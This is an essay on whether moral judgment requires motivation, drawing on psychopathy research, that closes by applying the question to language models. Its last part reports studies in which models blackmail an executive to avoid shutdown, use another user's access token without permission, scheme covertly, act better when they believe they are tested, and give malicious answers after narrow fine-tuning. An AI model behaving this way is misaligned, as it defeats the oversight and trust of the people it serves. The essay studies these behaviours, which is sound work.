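Many internalists deny step 2 and say that these people only repeat what others call wrong. Some weaken internalism so that step 1 no longer describes it. Step 3 is also open to doubt. Even a faint reluctance to hurt people would be enough for internalism, and crimes can't rule that out, because a robber may have had some motive to spare his victim and a stronger one to take the money. Laboratory studies have found weaker responses to other people's distress in psychopathy, but not a complete absence. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018), in *Psychopathy*, describe an article in which the philosopher Heidi Maibom reaches a similar conclusion about empathy.

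### The case for internalism

*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) uses an example to show why internalism is attractive. Suppose you persuade a friend that people in her position ought to give to charity, and then discover that she isn't inclined to give a penny. You would probably suspect that she had never really agreed. Externalists can explain your suspicion too. Moral judgments move most people at least a little, so a total lack of motivation is good evidence, though not proof, of insincerity.

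Michael Smith gave a different argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a woman has always meant to vote for one party, and is then convinced by an argument that voting for another would be right. If she is a good person, her motivation will change too. Internalists expect this, but externalists have to explain it by a separate desire, presumably the desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that this desire looks more like a fetish than a virtue, because good people care directly about justice or their children, and not about rightness as such. But people can have both kinds of concern. A father who loves his son may still need the thought that he ought to visit the son in hospital on an evening when he would rather stay at home.

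The dispute matters because it bears on what moral judgments are. Many philosophers hold that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. The belief that there is beer in the fridge, for example, motivates only people who want beer. If that is right and moral judgments always motivate, then moral judgments must be at least partly like desires, which makes it harder to see how they could be true or false.

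### The amoralist and practical reason

The externalist David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can easily imagine an amoralist, someone who accepts that morality forbids an act and asks why he should care. Philosophers have worked hard to answer the amoralist, so they evidently find his question intelligible. This isn't conclusive, since mathematicians tried for centuries to square the circle, which turned out to be impossible.

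More ordinary cases also count against the strong form of internalism in step 1. A severely depressed woman may think she ought to ring her mother but have no inclination to do that or anything else. Smith therefore defended a conditional form, in which a moral judgment necessarily motivates a person if she is practically rational. In his view, to judge an act right is roughly to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational, with all the relevant facts and a coherent set of desires. Someone who believes this but doesn't want to do it is inconsistent by her own standards. Other internalists require the person to be psychologically normal instead of practically rational.

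A psychopathic person is a counterexample to Smith's version only if he is practically rational, so a defender can accept steps 2 and 3 and attribute the person's indifference to irrationality. But this condition makes internalism empty if being rational simply means being moved by your own moral judgments, so Smith's defenders need a way to identify irrationality that doesn't mention moral motivation. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, doubt that any condition will cover depression, apathy and every other state that can block moral motivation while excluding states that can't.

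Communal internalism requires only that a person who makes moral judgments belong to a society where such judgments generally motivate people. Psychopathy does not contradict this view, because people with psychopathy live among others whose moral judgments generally do motivate them.

### Reporting what others call wrong

The reply that an apparent amoralist is really like Ben goes back to *The Language of Morals* (1952) by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who is not the Robert Hare of the psychopathy checklist. Smith added a comparison with a woman blind from birth who uses an instrument to name colours and never makes a mistake. It is debatable whether she has the concept of red.

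Externalists can change the example to meet this reply. In the new version, a man thinks that eating meat is wrong, though everyone he knows disagrees, and he eats steak without a qualm. He can't be reporting what the people around him call wrong. An internalist can say that the man is reporting what vegetarians call wrong, or that he doesn't mean it. But if his indifference is the only reason to doubt his sincerity, the internalist is assuming the conclusion.

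*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) avoids this circularity. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls wrong without believing that any of them are. Levy thinks that the offenders in the study by Aharoni and his colleagues did much the same when they sorted moral wrongs from conventional ones. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their scores, as one might expect if they were working out a pattern from what other people say. Knowing that an act is wrong requires believing that it is, and Levy thinks that many psychopathic offenders don't believe it.

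His argument can be tested. If it is right, people with psychopathy should deny that some moral rules bind them when they are asked the right questions and have no reason to impress anyone. The study by Fede and colleagues partly supports this, since its psychopathic participants more often said that acts such as stealing were not wrong. But in the study by Young and colleagues, psychopathic prisoners condemned deliberate harm as strongly as other prisoners did. People who say that stealing isn't wrong are also not amoralists, because an amoralist would judge it wrong without being moved by that judgment.

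Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, tries to settle the matter by looking at how people with psychopathy make decisions. They give nearly the same moral verdicts as everyone else and often cite "the rules", but they seem to give neither the rules nor other people's welfare any weight when deciding what to do. Finlay concludes that their moral judgments defer to other people's view of what counts as a reason. This argument doesn't settle the matter, because Carl would make decisions in the same way. Assuming that a person's own standards must carry weight in his decisions comes very close to assuming internalism.

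Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators wanted a reaction that prisoners couldn't fake, so they used a priming task, which tests whether seeing a word affects a person's response to what comes next. In prisoners with low psychopathy scores, words for moral wrongs such as "murder" automatically triggered negative responses in under a second. The effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners with high scores, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths use moral words in inverted commas, and that courts should treat them much like defendants who are legally insane.

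He modelled the task on tests of implicit racial bias, but that comparison counts against his conclusion. Many people who sincerely believe in racial equality show some bias on such tests, and nobody infers that they are only reporting other people's opinion of racism. Likewise, a missing automatic reaction may show that a person lacks a feeling but not that he lacks a belief, and Carl might fail the test as badly as Ben.

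A more informative study would test whether a person's verdicts depend on what he thinks other people believe. If Ben learned that most people now approve of keeping found wallets, he would have no reason to keep calling it wrong, whereas Carl could think that most people were mistaken. Researchers could ask people about an act, show them surprising evidence about public opinion, and ask again in private. Most people shift their answers somewhat toward the majority's, so the researchers would need to check whether people with psychopathy shift more.

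### Whether morality comes from feeling or reason

Sentimentalists hold that normal moral judgment is grounded in emotion, while rationalists hold that it depends on reason. Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopathy threatens rationalism. People with psychopathy can reason and work out what others think, but the psychopathic patients in Blair's 1995 study didn't distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Autistic children do, although they have more trouble working out what others think. Nichols inferred that the patients lacked an emotional response to suffering, and that normal moral judgment depends on that response.

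Prinz goes further and concludes that people with psychopathy use the word "wrong" without having the concept, because he defines moral attitudes in terms of dispositions to guilt and blame. He is therefore an internalist who denies step 2.

Both arguments depend on psychopathic people being bad at moral judgment, whereas the argument against internalism depends on their being good at it. Evidence that weakens the first two therefore tends to strengthen the third, and vice versa. When Aharoni and his colleagues failed to find the deficit that Blair had reported, sentimentalists lost some of their support, and opponents of internalism seemed to gain a real example of an amoralist. Jurjako and colleagues describe a general shift among philosophers, some of whom now study which values people with psychopathy endorse instead of asking whether they grasp morality at all.

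An amoralist who reasoned well would still be a problem for rationalists. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine distinguishes a conceptual claim, roughly that moral demands must be demands of reason, from a substantive claim that reason does make such demands. A fully rational amoralist would threaten the substantive claim. Anyone who gave up that claim but kept the conceptual one would have to conclude that there are no moral demands, and Zarpentine would rather give up both claims than morality.

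Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that people with psychopathy have impaired practical reasoning, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Newman and Kosson's experiment fits this view, since the chance of winning money made psychopathic offenders worse at avoiding losses. Finlay suggests that imprudence and callousness might be connected because concern for your own future and concern for others may both require you to imagine vividly how somebody will feel in circumstances that aren't present.

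But poor practical reasoning doesn't reliably make people callous. EVR, the accountant who lost part of his frontal lobe, ruined his own life without becoming cruel to others, and many impulsive people feel terrible about what they have done. Maibom's argument is stronger as a defence of Smith, because anyone who uses a callous offender as a counterexample to conditional internalism must first show that the offender is practically rational.

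In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett defended rationalism by comparing psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others feel, yet they care about doing right. Kennett argued that if moral concern came from empathy, they should be as indifferent as people with psychopathy. She concluded that a concern to act on reasons, of the kind Kant described, can make someone a moral agent.

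Her comparison does show that skill at working out what others think and feel isn't what makes people care. But a person can have weak cognitive empathy and ordinary affective empathy, and the autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study said they would mind hurting a victim as much as other boys did. A sentimentalist can therefore say that these boys care because they feel for others once they realise someone is upset.

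### Patients who used to care

Adina Roskies based her case against internalism on patients like EVR. She argued that they still make moral judgments but have lost the motivation. As evidence, she cited the fact that they don't sweat in the usual way when they see disturbing pictures. These patients are better candidates than people with psychopathy in one respect, because EVR had used the word "wrong" for decades in the same way as everyone around him, and it would be odd if an operation had changed what he meant by it.

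Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that internalism concerns people's judgments about what they themselves ought to do now. The patients had mostly given opinions about imaginary situations or other people. They might know that people should keep their promises and still fail to conclude that they must now leave the house to keep one. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes internalism hard to test, because acting on such a conclusion is often the best evidence that someone has reached it.

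The evidence from sweating is also weak, because sweating measures arousal, and a person can pay the gas bill out of a sense of duty without sweating. EVR's imprudence doesn't show that he had lost all moral motivation either. Evidence from patients like him strongly supports step 2 but gives little support to step 3.

In *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar argued that both sides beg the question about psychopathy. Externalists count what psychopathic people say as moral judgment because they don't think judgment requires motivation, and internalists refuse to count it because they think it does. Kumar proposed identifying moral judgment the way biologists identify a species, by a cluster of features that normally occur together. A person who makes a moral judgment typically regards an act as seriously wrong, wrong in other places too, and wrong whatever an authority says.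 He concluded by this standard that psychopathic people have an impaired capacity for moral judgment but don't lack it entirely. Psychopathy is therefore not a clear counterexample to internalism, though he also thought internalism explains the impairment badly.

The features Kumar uses to identify moral judgments are largely those tested in Turiel's interview, which people can fail while making good moral judgments about harm. Kumar's view that psychopathy is an unclear case looks sounder than his standard, because other evidence also suggests that people with psychopathic traits have a weakened grasp of norms rather than none.

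### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists conflict. Björnsson and colleagues cite a survey of 102 specialists in metaethics, in which 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 accepted or leaned towards externalism. Philosophers' theories may also influence their intuitions, so some researchers have surveyed people who aren't philosophers.

Nichols described a psychopathic criminal called John to 26 undergraduates. John has killed people for their money, and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is wrong, and 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's internalism.

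Björnsson and colleagues gave 93 online workers the same story, word for word, and only 48% said yes. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance. They also point out that the story doesn't say John is practically rational, or that he has no moral motivation at all. People may credit a murderer with understanding because they want to hold him responsible. Someone can also understand a moral rule, in one sense, without believing it.

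Strandberg and Björklund had tried to avoid some of these problems. They described to 176 people, nearly all students, a woman who watches a television programme on famine in Sudan and has no inclination at all to give money. They then asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give. Each participant read several versions of the story.

| What the story adds | Said yes |
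|---|---|
| nothing | 76% |
| she is mentally healthy | 79% |
| she is deeply depressed | 79% |
| she is apathetic | 60% |
| she is a psychopath | 42% |

Participants said yes equally often about the healthy woman and the depressed one. If they thought as conditional internalists do, most would have said no about the healthy woman and yes about the depressed one. Fewer said yes about the psychopath, mainly because only 35% of those who had never studied philosophy did. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that these people don't think a moral judgment requires motivation, since they accepted judgments without it in the other stories. They may think that someone without empathy can't make moral judgments at all.

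The same two researchers joined Björnsson and others in the later study, which supports the opposite conclusion. Its participants read about a woman who classifies acts as "morally wrong" like everyone else, but this never influences her choices. She is buying a phone, and the shop has two identical ones at the same price. If she picks the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She thinks not picking it is the kind of act she classifies as wrong, but doesn't have the slightest impulse to pick it. Since the left phone costs her nothing extra, self-interest can't be outweighing a weak moral motive.

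The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference. In one version she did care, but struggled with herself because she preferred the colour of the other phone. In another, she called acts wrong only because most people did. The table shows how many participants said that she understood, believed or herself thought that her choice was wrong. Dashes mark questions the researchers didn't ask.

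| The woman in the shop | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| struggles, then gives in | 85% | 80% | – |
| is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% | – |
| lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| is indifferent for no stated reason | 55% | 36% | – |
| only follows other people's usage | 51% | 45% | 20% |

People were much more willing to credit her with understanding than with belief, which may be why Nichols got such a high figure. They don't seem to have done this in order to blame her, since in further versions they credited her with understanding about equally often whether she shot a hiker or a parked motorcycle.

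Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist idea of moral belief. Participants often said that the woman believed her choice was wrong when she had some motivation, but rarely when she lacked it for no reason. Björnsson and colleagues discount the 46% who said that the woman without empathy believed this, because nearly as many said the same when she was only following other people's usage. Participants may have been using "believes" loosely in both cases.

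The last column is less favourable to internalism. Only 20% said that the woman who followed other people's usage *herself* thought her choice was wrong, so this question did distinguish reporting from judging. Yet 49% said the same of the woman without empathy. A loose use of words could explain 20 of those 49 percentage points, but the other 29 look like real acceptance of an amoralist. The figure was lower, at 32%, in a smaller Swedish sample.

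In the first study, 79% accepted an unmoved but healthy person, while only 36% accepted an unexplained one in the second. The difference in the questions probably mattered more than the difference in the stories. The first study asked whether something *could* be the case and the second whether it *was*, and people may easily grant that something is possible without believing it of anyone. The stories differed in that the famine story concerns a single kind of act, and its heroine might respond to other duties, while nothing the phone buyer calls wrong ever moves her. But in a follow-up to the first study, 81% accepted a whole society whose members were never moved by anything they classed as morally required.

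Surveys like these can show how people use the word "believes" and whether a philosopher's confident intuition is widely shared. That evidence is relevant if internalism is a claim about what moral words mean, and an even split suggests that the meaning isn't settled or that people use the words in two ways. But surveys can't show what happens in people's minds when they make moral judgments, just as finding that most people call whales fish wouldn't show that whales are fish.

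### Which level counts as judgment

Much of the dispute is about which of the four levels of grasping a norm counts as "judgment". If applying a norm to new cases is enough, internalism is false, because Ben and any good anthropologist can do that without being moved. Prinz holds that a judgment has to include being moved, which makes internalism true by definition. The two sides could agree on every fact about Ben and Dora and still disagree about which of them judges that keeping the wallet is wrong.

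Externalists and internalists disagree about the facts in Carl's case. Externalists think that someone could hold a norm as his own standard without feeling any motivation to follow it. Internalists who don't make their view true by definition expect that anyone who seems to be like Carl will turn out either to be reporting other people's standards, like Ben, or to have some weak motivation. The evidence slightly favors the internalists, since people with more psychopathic traits seem not only to ignore norms against harm but also to endorse them less. But even if endorsement and motivation decline together in most people, a few could still endorse a norm without being motivated to follow it, and one real case like Carl's would refute the claim that this is impossible.

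Researchers could look for a man like Carl by turning the story about the phones into an experiment. They would first need evidence that a person holds the standard as his own, for instance that he keeps to it when he learns that most people disagree. Then they would let him choose repeatedly, in private, between identical goods at the same price, where buying one sends money to people in need. Even the faintest moral motive should tip these choices toward the charitable option, so a man like Carl would pick it only about half the time.

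## Whether trained AI systems could internalise values

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. They can report the norm about found wallets and apply it to a parcel left at the wrong door, so they do at least as well as Ben. Developers would like them to be more like Dora, because people increasingly let chatbots send emails and write software without checking each step.

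Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, but one can apply the four levels to them without answering that question. Here, a system endorses a norm if it keeps treating the norm as its own standard when someone tells it to stop. The norm moves the system if it affects the system's behaviour both when nobody is checking and when breaking the norm would help it finish its task.

### Hardwired rewards and learned values

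Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies human social instincts in the hope of giving something similar to a future AI that learns the way the brain does. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem starts out more or less random and learns everything it knows. The Steering Subsystem, which genes specify, supplies rewards, so that eating when hungry feels good and pain feels bad.

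Engineers call this reinforcement learning. A program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high number. Programmers write the rule that sets the reward, while in Byrnes's model the brain's rule came from evolution.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that much of compassion and norm-following comes from one hardwired circuit that responds to other people's feelings. Nobody has found this circuit. He divides its rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

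| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

A hardwired circuit might detect a crying face, but a friend's misery also hurts when she is in another country. Byrnes gives a similar example, in which genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider bothered you, you could get rid of the feeling by shutting your eyes. He proposes that the brain learns to predict its own hardwired reactions, and that these predictions can set off real rewards and punishments, so that just thinking about the spider or the friend can be unpleasant.

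Approval Reward could produce internalisation because Dora can imagine what people she admires would think of her returning the wallet, and feel proud even when nobody is there. Neither her pride nor her sympathy contains a rule about wallets, so Byrnes's model is not a form of moral nativism and is close to Prinz's view. However, Approval Reward also resembles the readiness to adopt local norms that Chudek and Henrich describe.

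Byrnes often uses "sociopath" loosely, for anything that is callous and lies whenever it benefits from lying. He is more tentative about real sociopaths. He likes the theory that some of them have chronically low bodily arousal, which weakens both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. This fits the finding that offenders with more callous and manipulative traits respond less to threats. But that link is modest, and Newman's psychopathic prisoners showed normal fear when they attended to the danger. Low arousal may partly explain some cases of psychopathy, but it is unlikely to explain them all.

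### Why reward might make a system ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that a powerful AI trained by reinforcement would be ruthless by default ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). An AI that could found companies and run them for years would need some way to find the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks there are only two in practice. The AI could search for whatever actions will bring about the outcomes it wants, or it could copy people who already know what to do.

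A search of the first kind also finds loopholes. Byrnes cites examples from a 2020 post by the AI company DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. It learned to flip the red block over instead. Byrnes expects the same to happen to moral rules, so that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

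Suppose an AI receives an average reward of 0.6 for an honest answer, 1 for a lie that nobody catches and −1 for a lie that somebody does. If people catch a fraction *q* of its lies, the average reward for lying is

(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*.

When people catch 30% of lies, lying earns 0.4, which is less than honesty earns. If the AI becomes skilful enough that people catch only 5%, lying earns 0.9, and the AI's conduct could change completely even though nobody changed the rewards. Similarly, the man who returns wallets because he suspects a hidden camera would start keeping them once he was sure there wasn't one.

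Humans learn from rewards too, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them, and he says nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rewards for a machine.

The examples of loopholes are real but come mostly from simple systems with a single, badly specified goal. They show that reward can produce ruthlessness, but not how often it will. The claim that competence comes only from copying someone or pursuing a goal is doubtful too. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that people also learn a great deal from being surprised.

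### What could go wrong with copied drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers building Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AI as a remedy, and thinks it would need both. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward holds this tendency back in people, because they take pride in respecting what others want.

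He worries about whom such an AI would care about. People seem to recognise one another through innate cues such as faces, voices and soft touch. With the wrong cues, an AI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People with ordinary sympathy can also turn it off. *Social drives 1* points out that someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can help, but can also look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy, or persuade himself that she is fine. A stronger sympathy drive makes all of these responses more tempting.

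Another worry is that good behaviour may depend on some chance of being caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out and feels ashamed. A vastly more capable AI might be certain that nobody could find out. But Byrnes also says that he doesn't much mind annoying people when he is sure he is right, and that he worries about being caught in lies that nobody would resent. He concludes that he mainly wants to be honest, and that avoiding disapproval is secondary. He thinks such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's designers set them up in the right way.

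Byrnes still worries that a desire for some outcome could gradually override a commitment to norms. An AI that wanted universal bliss and also wanted to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. He no longer thinks this is unavoidable, because an AI that cared about norms could notice the pattern and object to it. He thinks the two motives would have to be in balance, but doesn't know what the right balance is.

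How the AI acquires its pride also matters. Byrnes imagines Bob, who might become a proud wine connoisseur either because people he admires think highly of connoisseurs or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI. If the reward is someone's approval, the AI will probably learn to come across as honest before it learns to be honest, because approval depends on how it comes across. He prefers to start with something like a dislike of confusion, which might grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it.

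Byrnes supports most of this with introspection and everyday observation, and experiments might prove him wrong. But Kochanska found that toddlers' prompted obedience did not predict how they behaved alone, which gives some support to his distrust of approval.

### Whether caring needs special instincts

Alex Turner reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same picture of the brain. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he starts from the difficulty of finding the idea of a tree inside a trained neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The network develops the idea during training, and nobody can predict where it will end up. The idea of death likewise forms somewhere unpredictable in each brain, so genes can't contain instructions to find that idea and attach fear to it. By the same reasoning, they can't attach approval to the idea of fairness.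 This resembles the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, but it is used against nativism.

Turner and Quintin Pope then proposed that people learn their values from fairly simple rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was working, summarises the theory. For example, when a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile activates the woman's reward system. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with her friend. After many such episodes she has a "shard", which influences her decisions in situations involving friends. In this theory, her values are the whole collection of her shards.

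If this is right, human caring is itself a product of training, and suitable training might produce something like it in a machine. On this theory, reward sets a target and also strengthens whatever thoughts came before it. If two girls each own up to breaking a vase, one thinking about the neighbour's feelings and the other about looking good, the same praise would strengthen concern in the first and vanity in the second. An AI would then be ruthless only if ruthless reasoning had earned its rewards, but developers who saw only its good conduct couldn't tell which thoughts they had strengthened.

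Critics have objected that twin studies find human values to be heritable. Turner replies that mathematical skill is probably also heritable, even though nobody thinks genes contain algebra.

Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels are a better objection, because they show that genes can produce elaborate behaviour that doesn't depend on a particular learned idea in the brain. The behaviour needs only a simple trigger, such as the feel of a nut. A face or a cry might trigger sympathy in the same way.

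The joke example also relies on the friend's smile being rewarding. The brain may have a hardwired response to smiles, in which case Turner and Pope's view is close to Byrnes's. Or people may learn to like smiles because smiling adults fed and comforted them as babies. Byrnes would reply that a learned desire fades if its object stops predicting hardwired rewards, so adults should gradually stop caring about smiles that don't lead to such rewards.

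The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how social the hardwired rewards have to be. Parents of callous boys find that rewards work as well on them as on other boys. If ordinary rewards and an ordinary home were enough to produce caring, these boys' callousness would be surprising. But time-out seems to work less well on them, so a general insensitivity to punishment could also explain their callousness. Overall, this evidence slightly favours Byrnes.

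### Starting from imitation

Byrnes makes an exception for systems that learn by imitation. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, a stage called pretraining. Most of the people who wrote that text aren't ruthless, so Byrnes doesn't expect a model that imitates them to be ruthless by default. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining and very little from the reinforcement learning that follows.

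This doesn't reassure him about the future. He thinks one of two things will happen, and he expects both to lead to ruthless AI. Language models may go on imitating people and never get far beyond what people already know, in which case somebody will eventually build a different kind of AI. Otherwise, developers will find a way to make language models pursue outcomes much more powerfully.

To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years. Humans invented writing, mathematics and industry without textbooks. To do something comparable, the models would have to keep learning from their own discoveries, and something would have to determine which discoveries were worth keeping. Byrnes argues that whatever determined this would amount to a goal, and that training towards it would eventually outweigh what the models had learned from people.

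Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* raised several objections. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so evidence from older models may understate its importance. A model that begins by imitating people might also carry human-like motives into its later training and interpret new experiences through them, as adults do. This fits Turner and Pope's theory well, because reward would then be strengthening thoughts that were already fairly decent.

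Another objection is that developers could keep teaching good character throughout. Suppose human writing makes up all of a model's training at first, and every century in the box adds the same amount of new material. After 99 centuries, human writing makes up 1% of the total. But if developers reserved 5% of all new training for character, that share would never fall below 5%. The commenter who proposed continuing the training thought good character was more likely than not to survive. Another commenter thought developers would probably produce ruthless systems by accident unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were very lucky.

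A constant 5% might be plenty or far too little, and we can't settle which by reasoning about the box. Byrnes's reasoning applies most strongly to a system that learns for a very long time without human contact, and much less to one that people retrain every few months.

### What tests of language models have found

Researchers can compare the values a model states with the choices it makes. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 cultures with one of 11 social topics. They also asked the models to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The choices did not reliably match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied between models and settings.

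Choosing an action on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, so this test can't show whether respondents would still follow a norm when breaking it was useful. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of children by giving them real stickers to share.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to that in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. They gave each of 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Each model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans, and could read in the emails that an executive called Kyle intended to shut it down that afternoon. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. The table shows how often five of the models tried to blackmail him.

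| Model | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The models did not do this when they had no conflicting goal and faced no threat of replacement. Some of those that did resort to blackmail had first written in their reasoning that it was unethical. They had applied the norm correctly to a new case but still acted against it. That looks like knowing right from wrong without caring, but the norm might have had some influence and been outweighed by a stronger motive, as can happen even to Dora.

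The researchers had also designed the story so that blackmail was almost the only way out. A model that imitates human writing may have continued the story as a thriller writer would. Byrnes's exception depends on imitators copying decent people, but people also write a lot about villains.

In a further test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether its situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This raises a doubt about any test that the subject can recognise, as with Blair's patients, who may have been hoping for release. However, the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so something else in the model's reasoning may have affected both what it concluded and whether it attempted blackmail.

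Models have also exceeded their limits during ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a case where a user asked the model to submit a software change without giving it a login. The model found an access token that it recognised as another user's, and used the token instead of asking. Such cases are more realistic than the story about Kyle, but a few anecdotes can't show how common the behaviour is. The model may also have misjudged what the user would allow, in which case it misapplied the norm rather than lacking the motivation to follow it.

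In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote software with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked the retrained model a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave human beings. The original model never did. When the requests in the examples explained that the flawed software was for a class on security, the same training did not have this effect.

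The training examples contained the same flaws in both versions, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general about what sort of assistant it was. Good examples might have an equally broad effect, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach good character. But the change also suggests that the original model's good conduct was not very deeply rooted. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the damage (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), so the bad character wasn't deeply rooted either.

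In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to instil 11 different characters in three small models, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. The models learned from written descriptions of each character and from their own reflections on it. They kept to their characters under pressure better than models that had only been told to play a part. By the definition above, this is some evidence of endorsement. The method also worked for the malevolent character, so it does not ensure that the standards a model adopts are good.

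In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of principles against secretly breaking rules and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. In a varied set of tests, covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a much larger reduction than any seen in the treatment of callous adults. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models believing they are being tested, much as a toddler's obedience can depend on his mother being in the room.

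| Study | What the researchers compared | Highest level it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | stated values and choices on paper | endorsing |
| Lynch and colleagues | a model's reasoning and its act under threat | being moved |
| Betley and colleagues | answers before and after narrow training | endorsing |
| Maiya and colleagues | trained characters and instructed ones | endorsing |
| Schoen and colleagues | covert acts before and after training on principles | being moved, if the model takes the test for real |

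All five studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. The percentages may be quite different for newer models, but testing a system that can recognise a test will probably get harder as models become more capable.

### Where the comparison with psychopathy works

Psychopathy gives developers a reason not to infer a system's values from what it says about right and wrong. Psychopathic offenders can distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones, and language models can explain why blackmail is wrong, but neither ability shows whether they will follow a norm that conflicts with their goals. In the treatment studies, children's conduct improved far more than their callousness did, so a therapist who counted only fights would overestimate how much the children had changed. A developer who rewards good conduct and then measures only conduct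 could easily make the same mistake about a system's values.

In other respects the two cases are very different. Offenders with psychopathy are often impulsive, while the AI that Byrnes fears would be an excellent planner. He attributes the impulsiveness of human sociopaths to low arousal and doesn't think we can learn much from it about minds in general. The AI he fears would also lack social instincts altogether, whereas people with psychopathy seem to have weaker responses to distress, and some can strengthen them when asked.

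Language models also acquire morality in the opposite order from children. Crying upsets a baby long before it can understand a rule, and in Blair's account that distress makes the rules against harm matter. A language model begins with millions of sentences about harm, and anything like concern has to come from those sentences or from later training. If Anderson's two patients failed to learn morals because they lacked normal feelings, then models show that there is another way to acquire moral knowledge. This doesn't show that a child could learn the same way, because no child reads that much.

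Psychopathy is also a lasting trait of one person, whereas a language model can play a kind doctor in one conversation and a swindler in the next. Training it on 6,000 examples of bad software can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Judging whether "the model" cares may therefore be more like judging whether an actor cares from the parts he plays than like judging whether Carl does.
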